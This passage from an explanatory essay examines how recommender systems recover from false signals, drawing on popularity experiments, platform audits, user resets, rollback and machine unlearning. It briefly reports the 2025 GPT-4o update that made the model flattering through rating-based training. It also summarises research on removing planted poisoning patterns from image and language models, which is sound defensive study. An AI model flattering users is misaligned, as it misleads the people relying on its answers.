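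The result depends on the setting. False up-votes led to more up-votes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories about economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, who co-wrote the Music Lab papers, told MIT News that readers might correct false down-votes only on sites where people are generally positive. Two later experiments on social media support his doubt. False down-votes cut the final ratings of comments by 37%, while false up-votes raised the final ratings of posts by 11% on average but had no effect on comments.

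Readers can correct a false down-vote only if they see the comment. A site that hides low-rated comments prevents this correction, leaving the comment in much the same position as item A after its false non-clicks.

### Giving strangers a head start

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, handed out early success at random on real websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they chose projects that had no donations yet and gave each of them zero, one or four. On the review site Epinions, they gave good product reviews zero, one or four positive ratings. Van de Rijt's 2019 paper lists what happened next:

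| Site | Four gifts compared with none | Four gifts compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 8.16 times as many further donations | 1.91 times as many |
| Epinions | 1.19 times as many further positive ratings | 0.91 times as many |

Most of the benefit came from the first gift. The Kickstarter figures imply that a single donation multiplied later donations by about 4.3. Three more gifts less than doubled them again, and that difference was not statistically significant. The gifts also made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goal, which is what matters to the people who run them.

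The experiment on the petition site Change.org was less conclusive. The researchers added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 recent petitions. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People had practically stopped signing by then, so waiting longer would not have helped.

*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) therefore repeated the test with 400 petitions of its own, all about economic inequality in American states. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. Even 59 was too few to get a petition onto the site's "Popular" list, so the planted signatures could attract more only by influencing people who had already found the page.

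The planted signatures had very little effect. When the researchers left out people who signed several of the petitions, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 extra signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. It took roughly 150 planted signatures to produce one extra genuine one. When the researchers included the repeat signers, who supplied most of the signatures, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

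At that strength the feedback loop dies out immediately. If each signature brings in about 0.006 more, then 54 extra signatures bring in about a third of a signature, which in turn brings in about 0.002. But nothing removes the 54, so a chart sorted by total signatures would keep the favoured petition on top for good. The final difference wasn't much larger than the error the researchers planted, though it was permanent because the petitions had ended.

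### How strongly people have to follow

Van de Rijt's test for lock-in compares an option's current share with the share of new users who choose it. Suppose 80% of earlier users chose the worse of two options. If at least 80% of the next users also choose it, its lead holds or grows. If only 70% do, its share starts to fall, so later users see a smaller majority and fewer of them follow it. People can therefore be heavily influenced by popularity and still undo a false lead.

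He applied this test to several older experiments. In one, people judged the length of a line after actors had given the wrong answer. In another, they saw earlier guesses about which of two urns a ball came from. In a third, website visitors said whether they would sign petitions that supposedly had either over a million signatures or fewer than 100. In a wine tasting, fake ratings placed a wine spiked with vinegar above a normal one.

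| Choice | Earlier choices for the favoured option | Later choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Line length, all earlier answers wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Line length, one earlier answer right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Urns, most earlier guesses wrong | 90% | 77% |
| Petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Vinegar wine against normal wine | 88% | 17% |
| Kickstarter, four donations against one | 80% | 66% |

Every figure in the last column is lower than the one next to it, but some of these comparisons are weak evidence. When the earlier majority is 100%, later choices can't exceed it, and a single dissenter counts as a correction. The urn result also leaves a large majority for the wrong answer, so recovery from there could be slow. The experiments were too short to show the eventual outcome.

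Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people recruited online. They chose one option from each of seven pairs, such as wallpapers, pieces of music or film stars running for president. Among people who saw no counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option of each pair. He then gave that option about 93% of the false starting counts, with 100 to 138 against 7 to 9.

The first 100 people who saw these counts chose the worse option about half the time, and the next 100 chose it somewhat less often. From then on, most people chose the better option in every pair. All seven false leads had disappeared by the time about 3,450 people had seen the counts.

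The false start may still have had some lasting effect. Van de Rijt also ran a version in which the counts were visible but started at zero, which is the best guide to what would have happened without the error. In five of the seven choices, the share of people choosing the worse option differed by less than four percentage points between the two versions. With the false start, that share was five points higher in the election question and 12 points higher in a question about environmental measures (35.5% against 23.5%). These figures cover the whole run, including the first few hundred people, so the gap at the end was probably smaller.

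A small model helps to explain why some false leads disappear quickly and others seem permanent. Let q be the share of people who would choose the worse option without seeing any counts, s its share of the counts on display, and w the weight that people give to popularity, from 0 to 1. The chance that the next person chooses the worse option is then

(1 − w)q + ws.

In van de Rijt's own example, q is 15%, the first choices happen to give the worse option 95%, and people land halfway between the two, at 55%. That makes w one half. If there are N choices in the count, one more moves s by −(1 − w)(s − q)/N on average. Adding up these steps shows that as the count grows from N<sub>0</sub> to N, the excess s − q shrinks by a factor of

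(N<sub>0</sub>/N)<sup>1−w</sup>.

When w = 1, the model is a Pólya urn and the excess doesn't shrink, but at any lower value the false lead eventually disappears. A lead could lock in with w below 1 only if people followed large majorities more than in proportion to their size.

A w of about 0.3 fits the first 100 choices in van de Rijt's experiment. The table starts with that value, a q of 37% and false counts of 119 against 9, then changes one thing at a time.

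| Case | Further choices until the false lead is gone |
|---|---|
| As in the experiment | About 900 |
| Ten times as many planted choices | About 9,000 |
| w = 0.6 | About 4,800 |
| w = 0.9 | About 280 million |
| q = 49%, so the two options are almost equally good | About 28,000 |

In this model, recovery time depends most on w, the weight people give to popularity, and least on the size of the planted error, because it grows only in proportion to the error. With w at 0.9, a researcher who stopped after a few thousand choices would see a lead that looked permanent, although in the model it would eventually disappear. Recovery is also slow when the options are almost equally good, but users lose very little in the meantime.

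Nobody knows what w is on a large commercial platform. Salganik, Dodds and Watts expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because real markets also have advertising, critics and media attention.

### When people never see the better option

In all of these experiments, people could still find the unpopular items. They could scroll to the last song on the Music Lab list, and van de Rijt's participants saw both options side by side. In many recommenders, however, an item with a low score may not appear at all.

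Van de Rijt tested this in a separate 550-person version of his experiment. The planted counts were the same, but each new place in the sequence was randomly linked to two earlier ones, which could include the fictitious ones, and only the options chosen at those two places were available. If both had the same option, the computer recorded it automatically, so a participant made a choice only when the two differed.

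With a 93% lead, the two links both lead to the worse option about 86% of the time, and only about 13% of places offer a real choice. So even if most of the people who get to choose prefer the better option, the total barely moves. If a fraction c of them choose the worse one, its expected share of new choices is

s² + 2s(1 − s)c.

This is greater than s whenever c is above one half, and then the lead keeps growing until almost nobody sees the alternative. That happened in two of the seven questions. In the election question, 53.6% of people with a choice picked the worse option, compared with 39.6% of those who saw no counts. In the question about environmental measures, the figures were 55.1% and 31.0%. With 550 people, 53.6% is only weak evidence of a true majority, so the election result in particular could be due to chance.

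Van de Rijt counts only these two questions as lock-in, but false leads could also last a long time in the other five. In those, between 34.6% and 43.4% of people with a choice picked the worse option. If these percentages stayed the same, the formula implies that the false leads would take between about 570,000 and 40 billion further choices to disappear, about half of them automatic. When both options were always displayed, the same kind of lead disappeared within 3,450 choices.

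This is the strongest support for the permanence claim in these experiments, and it comes from the second premise. People are usually independent enough to correct a false number if they can compare the items themselves, but when the number also controls which items they see, the few who would correct it rarely get the chance.

### Reviews that sellers buy

Amazon sellers also plant false popularity, under less controlled conditions, when they buy fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed products whose sellers bought positive reviews through private Facebook groups. The number of reviews and the average rating rose when sellers bought reviews, but the rise was short-lived. After the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up, especially for new products.

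A false good review brings in customers, and some of them then write honest reviews. False clicks for item B corrected themselves in the same way under a greedy learner. This correction is much faster than waiting for people to ignore a false number, because buyers of a bad product have a reason to complain. But these sellers weren't chosen at random, and some of the fall may have happened because they bought reviews for products that were about to disappoint people anyway.

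The correction comes too late for people who have already bought the product. A study by He and colleagues used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to estimate the effect of manipulated ratings, and found that they raise sales substantially. Van de Rijt likewise says of his own results that someone who can distort popularity for a while may profit even if the distortion doesn't last. A seller can take the money, drop the product and start again under another name.

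False bad reviews are harder to correct in this way, because they put off the customers who would have contradicted them.

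## What live recommenders do after a misleading signal

The charts in those experiments showed every visitor the same counts, whereas an error in a user's profile mostly affects that user's feed. Several researchers have measured how long such an error affects recommendations on live services if nobody corrects it, either after a user's behaviour changes or after one unusual event is recorded.

### One extra video

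*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed, so nobody got more than one boosted clip. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day.

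Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still get one through normal ranking. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall.

Most of the treatment group never received a boosted clip, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than the group average. Luo and colleagues estimate that the clip raised recipients' late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average for all users. That average includes the third of users who never opened the app at night, so the rise was probably smaller relative to recipients' own usual use.

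The extra use outlasted the campaign. A separate weekly analysis gives these increases over the control group:

| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | 13.8% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Total use | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% | Not distinguishable from zero |

The effect on total use stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0% in weeks 1 to 6, though only weeks 3 to 5 were statistically significant at the 5% level. From week 7, Luo and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero. The late-night effect was much clearer and hadn't disappeared when the study ended. It halved within a week of the campaign and then took about seven more weeks to halve again, so no single half-life describes it. If the slow decline continued at the same rate, the effect would drop below 1% around week 22.

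### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting rise to what they call an inaction zone. They suppose the system had underestimated many users' interest in celebrity videos and so rarely showed them any. These users' ordinary behaviour therefore provided little evidence of the mistake, much as a greedy learner gets no data about an item it has dropped.

Their model adds a second obstacle. Changing the recommendations has a cost K, which stands for retraining, engineering work and internal approval. The platform therefore keeps its current estimate m<sub>0</sub> of a user's preference unless new data move the estimate far enough. After a batch of data, the new estimate is on average

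m = (1 − ω)m<sub>0</sub> + ωθ,

where θ is the user's true preference and ω is the weight of the new data, between 0 and 1. The platform adopts m only if it differs from m<sub>0</sub> by more than a threshold Δ, which means that ω × |θ − m<sub>0</sub>| has to exceed Δ.

Suppose a user would watch most if celebrity videos made up 30% of the feed, but the system's estimate is 10%. In the simplest version of the model, the threshold Δ equals √K, where K is the penalty for an update as a fraction of the user's maximum viewing. If K is 1%, the threshold is 10 percentage points. Routine data with a weight of 0.2 would move the estimate by four points, so the share would stay at 10%. A campaign that shows the user more celebrity videos might raise the weight to 0.6. The estimate would then move by 12 points, and the system would set the share at 22% after the campaign.

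This model allows for only one batch of routine data. If the system kept its evidence from one batch to the next, five routine batches would have a combined weight of 0.56 and move the estimate by 11 points, enough to trigger an update without a campaign. The error could then last forever only if routine data contain no information about the topic or if the error is smaller than the threshold. In the second case, even perfect data wouldn't trigger an update, but the error would also harm the platform less than correcting it would.

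Luo and colleagues don't claim that K is a measurable engineering cost. At a service like Yandex Music, which sends out new weights every ten minutes, one more small update takes almost no extra work, so an error would more likely persist because of a lack of exposure.

If this explanation is right, the campaign corrected an existing error in the recommender's estimates. The users' reactions were genuine, and later data kept confirming them. If a fault had recorded false interest in celebrity videos, the error would tend to correct itself, as it did with item B's false clicks. The eight weeks are therefore a poor guide to how long a false signal lasts. The experiment bears more directly on the error before the campaign, which routine data had failed to correct on a platform with over 400 million daily users. Luo and colleagues don't know how long that error had lasted.

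### Did the system change, or the users?

The explanation assumes that the users' tastes stayed the same and that the system learned something about them. The clips might instead have changed the users, for example by making them fonder of celebrities or more used to staying up.

Luo and colleagues' first evidence is the change in what the system recommended. They sorted videos into 38 categories and measured how often each had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in the feeds of celebrity fans before the experiment. The more often a category had appeared alongside it, the more that category's share of recommendations rose. This shows that the system changed its recommendations, but the system responds to users' behaviour, so it would also have changed them if users' tastes had changed.

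Another test better separates the two explanations. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, users should have become more likely to play the celebrity-related videos in their feeds. Users did play a larger share of their recommended videos, but the increase occurred in almost every category and had no significant link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues infer that the system had become better at picking videos within each category. With only 38 categories, though, the test could miss a moderate link, and they concede that users might have become more willing to watch anything on the platform. The evidence against this last possibility is that users didn't change how much time they spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose.

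The size of the changes also raises doubts. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos made up about 2.04% of the treatment group's recommendations instead of 2.03%, a relative increase of 0.58%. In a feed of 400 videos a day, that is one more celebrity video every three weeks, whereas gaming videos increased by about four a week. Time of day could explain some of the increase in gaming videos. The platform's ranking scores depend partly on the hour, so people who stay up later may get more gaming videos even if the system has learned nothing new about them.

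Luo and colleagues also expected the largest effect among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system would be least certain about them. The estimates follow that pattern, with increases of 1.1% and 1.7% in the two middle groups and 0.6% or less in the others, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant.

The results fit a change in the system but don't rule out a change in users' habits. A stronger experiment would randomly select half of the people who received a clip and keep their reactions to it out of the training data. If the extra late-night use lasted equally long in both halves, users' habits must have changed.

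The slow decline is also hard to interpret. The system may have gradually forgotten what it had learned about the treatment group. But the control group may also have benefited from what the system learned, as in A/B tests of exploration, which would narrow the gap without any forgetting. Because of this possible benefit to the control group, Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower limits.

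### How quickly YouTube drops an old interest

Audits measure forgetting more directly, because the auditor controls what an account watches. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots that log in to YouTube and replay the viewing histories of real Americans. Two bots begin with the same history, then one continues it while the other, the counterfactual bot, switches to something else. Apart from random variation, any later difference between their recommendations comes from the switch.

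To measure forgetting, the researchers chose 44 histories with a lot of far-right content. A bot watched 30 videos from one of them and then switched to the history of someone who mostly watched moderate channels. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations beside the current video were indistinguishable from a moderate viewer's. The old recommendations disappeared from the sidebar just as fast for bots that had watched 120 videos from the far-right history before switching.

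The homepage took longer to change. Its recommendations also became politically neutral on average after about 30 moderate videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. After the longer far-right history, the homepage was still becoming less partisan when the test ended. A likely reason for the difference is that the sidebar depends mainly on the current video and the homepage on the account's whole record.

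Even the homepage seems to favour recent behaviour. After 30 far-right videos and then 30 moderate ones, a profile that weighted every video equally would still be half far-right. The homepage's average had become neutral by then, although it was less partisan to begin with.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also examined short bursts of two to four far-right videos, which are closer to a brief misleading signal. After a burst, real users generally went on to watch more partisan videos than bots with the same history that then followed YouTube's recommendations. The burst therefore seems to have reflected a change in what the user wanted rather than set off a run of far-right recommendations.

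A recovery that takes 30 videos is quick for a heavy user but could take months for an occasional one. In the panel that supplied the histories, nine in ten YouTube viewers watched fewer than 140 videos on their desktop computers over 15 months. Even at 140, watching 30 videos would take more than three months. Viewing on phones would shorten this, and some people may not have been in the panel for the whole period.

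### Leaving a misinformation bubble

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) had bots watch 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. They ran ten bots on each of five topics. People labelled the recommended videos as promoting the theory (+1), neutral (0) or debunking it (−1). The table shows the average score of the top ten recommendations.

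| Topic | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

The promoting videos made recommendations significantly worse on only two topics, 9/11 and vaccines, so recovery can be measured only on these. For 9/11, the share of recommendations promoting the conspiracy rose from 14% to 43% and then fell to 13%. For vaccines, it rose from 2% to 13% and then fell to zero. Bots on the vaccine topic were also recommended far more debunking videos at the end than at the start, so their latest behaviour moved the feed past its starting point.

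Tomlein and colleagues labelled only the recommendations at the beginning and end of each phase, so recovery took at most 40 videos but could have taken five. They didn't label the homepage, where Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the influence of past viewing faded most slowly. The bots also kept watching videos about 9/11 throughout and changed only which side they watched. Someone who wants to stop seeing the subject altogether might get a different result.

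Recovery may have been easier in both YouTube experiments than it is in real life, because the bots watched a fixed list of videos regardless of what YouTube recommended. The second premise of the permanence claim, that the estimates decide which data come next, therefore didn't hold. The experiments show that YouTube drops an old interest when it receives plenty of evidence of a new one, but not how often a user who relies on the recommendations would come across videos that supply this evidence.

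### TikTok feeds that respond to the viewer

Bots on TikTok can react to the videos the feed recommends, so experiments with them preserve the feedback loop. A short signal strongly affects what a new account is shown. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), bots searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Of those 200 videos, 89 were on the topic, both for accounts that had searched for cooking and for those that had searched for sports betting.

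Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed accounts for longer. They gave 32 new bot-run accounts a starting interest in one of four topics by having each watch, like and bookmark 25 videos. For the next 15 days, the bots spent about an hour a day in the main feed. They watched, liked and bookmarked cooking videos and anything that matched their topic and their side of the argument, and skipped everything else after a second or two.

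The effect of the early signal lasted for some topics and faded for others. The eight accounts that started with climate change received only six videos about it, and those that started with vaccines received 126. The flat-earth accounts received 735, but cooking began to dominate their feeds after five days. By contrast, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 videos on the subject, and after the first day politics made up roughly 60 to 80% of their feeds for most of the test. That share dropped sharply towards the end of the third and sixth days, when TikTok seemed to be exploring other subjects, and recovered both times.

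Neither result isolates forgetting, because the bots kept watching videos on their first topic. That may be why the political feeds lasted, but the other topics faded even though the bots watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos whenever they appeared. Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may be suppressing topics prone to misinformation. Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics are both widely used.

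Another part of the audit comes closer to injecting a misleading signal. A second group of 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 on one of the four topics. Cooking soon dominated their feeds. Three days later, the bots searched for their topic again and watched another 25 videos about it. A burst that large had shaped the new accounts, but it had very little effect on what TikTok recommended to these accounts, which by then had a few days of other behaviour on record.

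This is compatible with the sleep-reminder experiment, where a single clip had an effect for weeks, because that effect was a difference of a few percent. Luo and colleagues could detect it only because they compared 200,000 people. An audit with a few dozen bots would miss it. A brief signal could therefore affect the average user for a long time, but too slightly for any one person to notice.

Real TikTok users report more trouble than the bots had. A Washington Post analysis of viewing histories from nearly 900 Americans (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) found that users who watched a mental-health video got more of them more easily, and had more trouble getting rid of them, than with many other topics. One woman said scrolling past such videos didn't seem to help. This may be partly because people don't skip as quickly as bots, and a few seconds' hesitation can count as interest.

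Users can also misjudge the effect of their skips. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that, contrary to popular belief, TikTok's recommendations don't reflect what a user has just done. A person who skips three unwanted videos and immediately gets a fourth may conclude that skipping is useless before the system has taken those skips into account.

### Measured recovery times

The table combines these results. The first two rows measure how much people used an app, and the others measure what it recommended, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

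| Study | Early signal | Later behaviour | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, total use | One boosted clip | Users did as they liked | No detectable effect from week 7 |
| Luo and colleagues, late-night use | One boosted clip | Users did as they liked | Halved in a week and again by about week 8, with 3.6% remaining |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, sidebar | 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history | Moderate videos only | About 30 videos |
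| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, homepage | 30 videos from a far-right history | Moderate videos only | Neutral on average after about 30 videos, but not fully clear after 90 |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, homepage | 120 videos from a far-right history | Moderate videos only | Incomplete when the test ended |
| Tomlein and colleagues, 9/11 and vaccines | 40 promoting videos | 40 debunking videos | At most 40 videos |
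| Pecher and colleagues, flat earth | 25 videos | Same topic and cooking | Cooking dominant after 5 days |
| Pecher and colleagues, US politics | 25 videos | Same topic and cooking | No lasting decline in 15 days |

In the tests where behaviour really changed, most of the old interest disappeared from the recommendations within a few dozen videos. An active user's profile therefore largely recovers from this kind of damage on its own, though a weak trace of the old interest can last much longer. The evidence comes mainly from YouTube, and a music service may behave differently. *Textual User Taste* (2026), which describes the written taste profiles that Spotify generates for millions of listeners, lists adapting to short-term changes as one of the profiles' weaknesses. A mother whose child has been using her speaker might therefore wait longer for her recommendations to recover than these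 figures suggest.

### What audits can't detect

The accounts in these audits had short histories. The longest forgetting test on YouTube began with 120 videos, whereas some people have used the same account for ten years. Since the longer history faded from the homepage more slowly, an old account might take far more than 90 videos to recover from a long-standing error. A brief error might matter less on such an account, because the many genuine records would outweigh it. Pecher and colleagues also warn that TikTok may explore more with new accounts, which would make their feeds easier to change.

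Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots also watched faster than real users do, fitting several months of viewing into two or three days. If YouTube gives views less weight as days pass, real users' old interests would fade after fewer videos than the bots' did.

Even careful audits can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier bot studies after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Data obtained under European privacy law also suggested that TikTok may ignore bots' explicit actions, such as likes, in some kinds of audit. If so, an old interest might persist in an audit only because TikTok ignored the bot's attempts to change it.

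Audits that follow individual accounts can't detect most damage to item scores. Suppose false non-clicks have pushed a song out of everyone's recommendations. The audit's bots record only what appears in their feeds, so their data can't distinguish the missing song from one that nobody would have liked.

Damage to the shared weights is equally hard to find. Two bots with different histories get recommendations from the same model, so an error that affects every user appears in both feeds and cancels out when the auditor compares them. To measure it, someone would have to compare the live model with one trained without the false data, and only the platform has the records to train the second one.

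## Repair from outside: resets, rollback and retraining

Users or operators may be able to repair damage that a live recommender doesn't correct on its own. The fourth premise of the permanence claim therefore also requires that nobody can do so soon enough to be useful. Users can press a feedback button or reset their profile. Operators can restore an older model, clean the log and retrain, or deliberately show a neglected item.

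### Telling the system it is wrong

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers were randomly assigned either to one of four groups, in which the button sent YouTube different signals, or to a control group, in which it sent nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each a rejected video and a later recommendation, and counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar.

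According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of bad recommendations, "Remove from watch history" 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Even "Don't recommend channel" didn't fully block the rejected channel, whose videos fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%. The buttons worked about as well after four weeks as in the first week. Overall, bad recommendations also became rarer over time. Mozilla thinks this could be because YouTube gradually lowers its estimate of interests that users don't act on.

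*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested the buttons with bots and found that "Not interested" was clearly the most effective. This ranking differs from Mozilla's, probably because bots follow a script, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could reject one video and then watch another like it.

The same button worked well on TikTok, although users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan and colleagues took an account that had watched cooking videos and copied its viewing history to several new accounts, then had each react differently to the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it and 16% for those that skipped it. For accounts that pressed "Not interested" on every cooking video, it made up 4.75%, statistically indistinguishable from its share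 in the feed of an account with no such history. Across 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten.

Some accounts then stopped objecting and watched the topic again. Relative to accounts that kept objecting, these accounts saw the topic come back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but a new account that watched those videos would also have received more of them, so the test can't show how much of the old interest had survived.

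All these buttons only let users reject what the system shows. Users can correct a false interest in cooking but not a false dislike of jazz, because no jazz appears in the feed to react to. A written request can correct that false dislike. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) introduces a Facebook page called "Your algorithm", where users add topics they want to see, and promises that recommendations will respond within the same session. Facebook combines these requests with what it has already inferred from likes, comments and viewing, and Meta doesn't mention deleting any of that. The ranking systems still decide what appears, as Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?*.

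### Resets and exclusions

A reset changes more than a button does, but it usually leaves some of the user's data in place. Grover and Wang, two TikTok product managers, wrote when the company introduced its "refresh" option that it shows people a feed as if they had just signed up. Filters and followed accounts don't change. Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, told Mozilla that refreshing deletes no data from TikTok's servers and that old topics can return after a while. He recommends a new account to anyone who wants a real fresh start. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test the refresh option, so Romano's account remains an expert's opinion.

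Instagram's reset clears recommendations in three parts of the app, and personalisation then starts again, according to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024). The technology site TechPP (2025) reports that past likes, comments and follows remain and that users can't undo the reset. Someone who followed accounts because of an interest the system wrongly inferred has to unfollow them separately, and Instagram offers a list for this during the reset.

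The main drawback of a reset is that it erases true preferences along with false ones. A smaller drawback is that bad data can then skew the profile as easily as it would a new one.

Spotify instead lets listeners exclude specific music, which makes past and future plays of it count for less but doesn't delete them. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that nearly all of Spotify's music recommendations rely on a few shared systems, which store a user's recent listening, top artists and embedding. The engineers applied exclusions inside those systems, so one exclusion affects the home page, search, radio and weekly playlists. According to Spotify's help page, the change takes up to 48 hours, or until the following week for some playlists.

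This would help the mother whose child uses her smart speaker if the child always plays the same playlist. But the same songs still count when played outside that playlist, and Spotify lets users exclude only playlists and tracks. If the child asks for songs by name, the mother may have to exclude them one at a time.

User controls are designed to correct one person's recommendations. If a fault has pushed item A out of everyone's feed, the people who would like it don't know it is missing, and resetting their profiles won't correct the item's score.

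### Going back to a saved model

Rolling back means replacing the live model with a copy saved before the fault. The operator needs such a copy and has to know roughly when the fault began. Rolling back also discards everything the model has learned since the copy was saved. A music service that releases new weights every ten minutes and finds a fault after three weeks would have to discard about 3,000 versions, including what they had learned about songs released in those weeks.

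A rollback restores an earlier model but leaves the log unchanged. If the restored model resumes training on records from the fault period, it learns the same error again. User profiles may need a separate repair, since a system can store them outside the model.

OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is a well-documented repair of a feedback-driven fault. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as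 a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

This case was easier to repair than most faults in an online recommender. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on ratings it had already collected, rather than updating it continuously with each new one, and had released the result as a separate version, so the previous version was still intact. The ratings may also have been sincere, in which case OpenAI had to change how training used them rather than find and delete false ones.

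### Deleting false records and retraining

An operator can keep what the system learned after the fault by deleting the false records and training a new model on the rest. Starting from new weights also avoids the trouble some networks have unlearning a bad start. But the remaining records capture users' real reactions to a distorted selection of items, which limits what retraining can achieve.

Suppose 50 false non-clicks lead a greedy recommender to show item B instead of item A 10,000 times. The log then contains 0 clicks in 50 showings for A and about 5,000 in 10,000 for B. Deleting the 50 false records leaves A with no records. Without the fault, the system would probably have shown A thousands of times, and cleaning the log cannot recover how those visitors would have reacted.

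A returns only if the system gives items without data a trial showing or a high enough default estimate, just as when a sliding window has dropped all of A's records. But if A already had 60 clicks in 100 correctly recorded showings before the fault, deleting the false records restores its estimate to 60% and returns it to first place immediately.

A recommender that ranks items by total clicks would still put B first, by 5,000 clicks to 60. Those clicks are genuine, like the later draws in the Pólya urn, so the operator has to restart from the counts before the fault or stop ranking by totals.

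Deleting only the false records can create a new bias. Suppose the site shows A 1,000 times and 600 visitors click, but a fault erases half of the clicks. The log then contains 300 clicks and 700 non-clicks, of which 300 are false. If engineers delete exactly those 300, A has 300 clicks in 700 showings, or 43%, and still ranks below B. The deleted records all came from visitors who liked A, so the remaining sample contains too few of those visitors. Changing the false records back to clicks gives the correct 60%. If the engineers can't do that, they should delete all of A's records from the period, including the accurate ones.

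### When only some of the bad records are known

Often the engineers can't find every false record. In the earlier case, A has 60 clicks in 100 honest showings plus 50 false non-clicks, so its estimate is 40%. Deleting 30 of the false records raises the estimate only to 50%, level with B, so the engineers have to find at least 31 before A leads again.

Removing the influence of bad records is harder with neural networks, and retraining them on a large log takes a lot of compute. Machine unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without certain records. Researchers developed many of these methods for privacy requests, where the operator knows exactly which records to remove.

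Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied unlearning when the operator knows only some of the bad data. They corrupted image datasets either by adding a small pattern to some images and mislabelling them, so that the network learned to respond to the pattern, or by swapping labels between two classes. Most unlearning methods, as well as retraining from scratch without the known bad images, worked only if the operator had identified most of the corrupted images. Retraining otherwise failed because the undiscovered images taught the new network the same mistake.

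One method shrinks the weights that matter most to the known bad pictures. It could remove the planted pattern even when the operator had found only a small fraction of the bad pictures. It had little success with swapped labels, which are more like false clicks.

Later results are mixed. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of planted data in image and language models, even with a large computing budget. *A Cognac Shot to Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for networks that learn from links between records. Its method removed most of the damage when the operator had found only 5% of the corrupted data. Some recommenders use such networks to connect users and items, but these experiments tested classification.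 None of the three papers studied a model whose outputs also determined its later data.

### Giving more weight to rare showings

Reweighting addresses the system's distorted choices about which data to collect, not the false records. It weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the system would collect it, as in the correction for police patrols. In a recommender, this can also correct for showing an item mostly to the wrong people.

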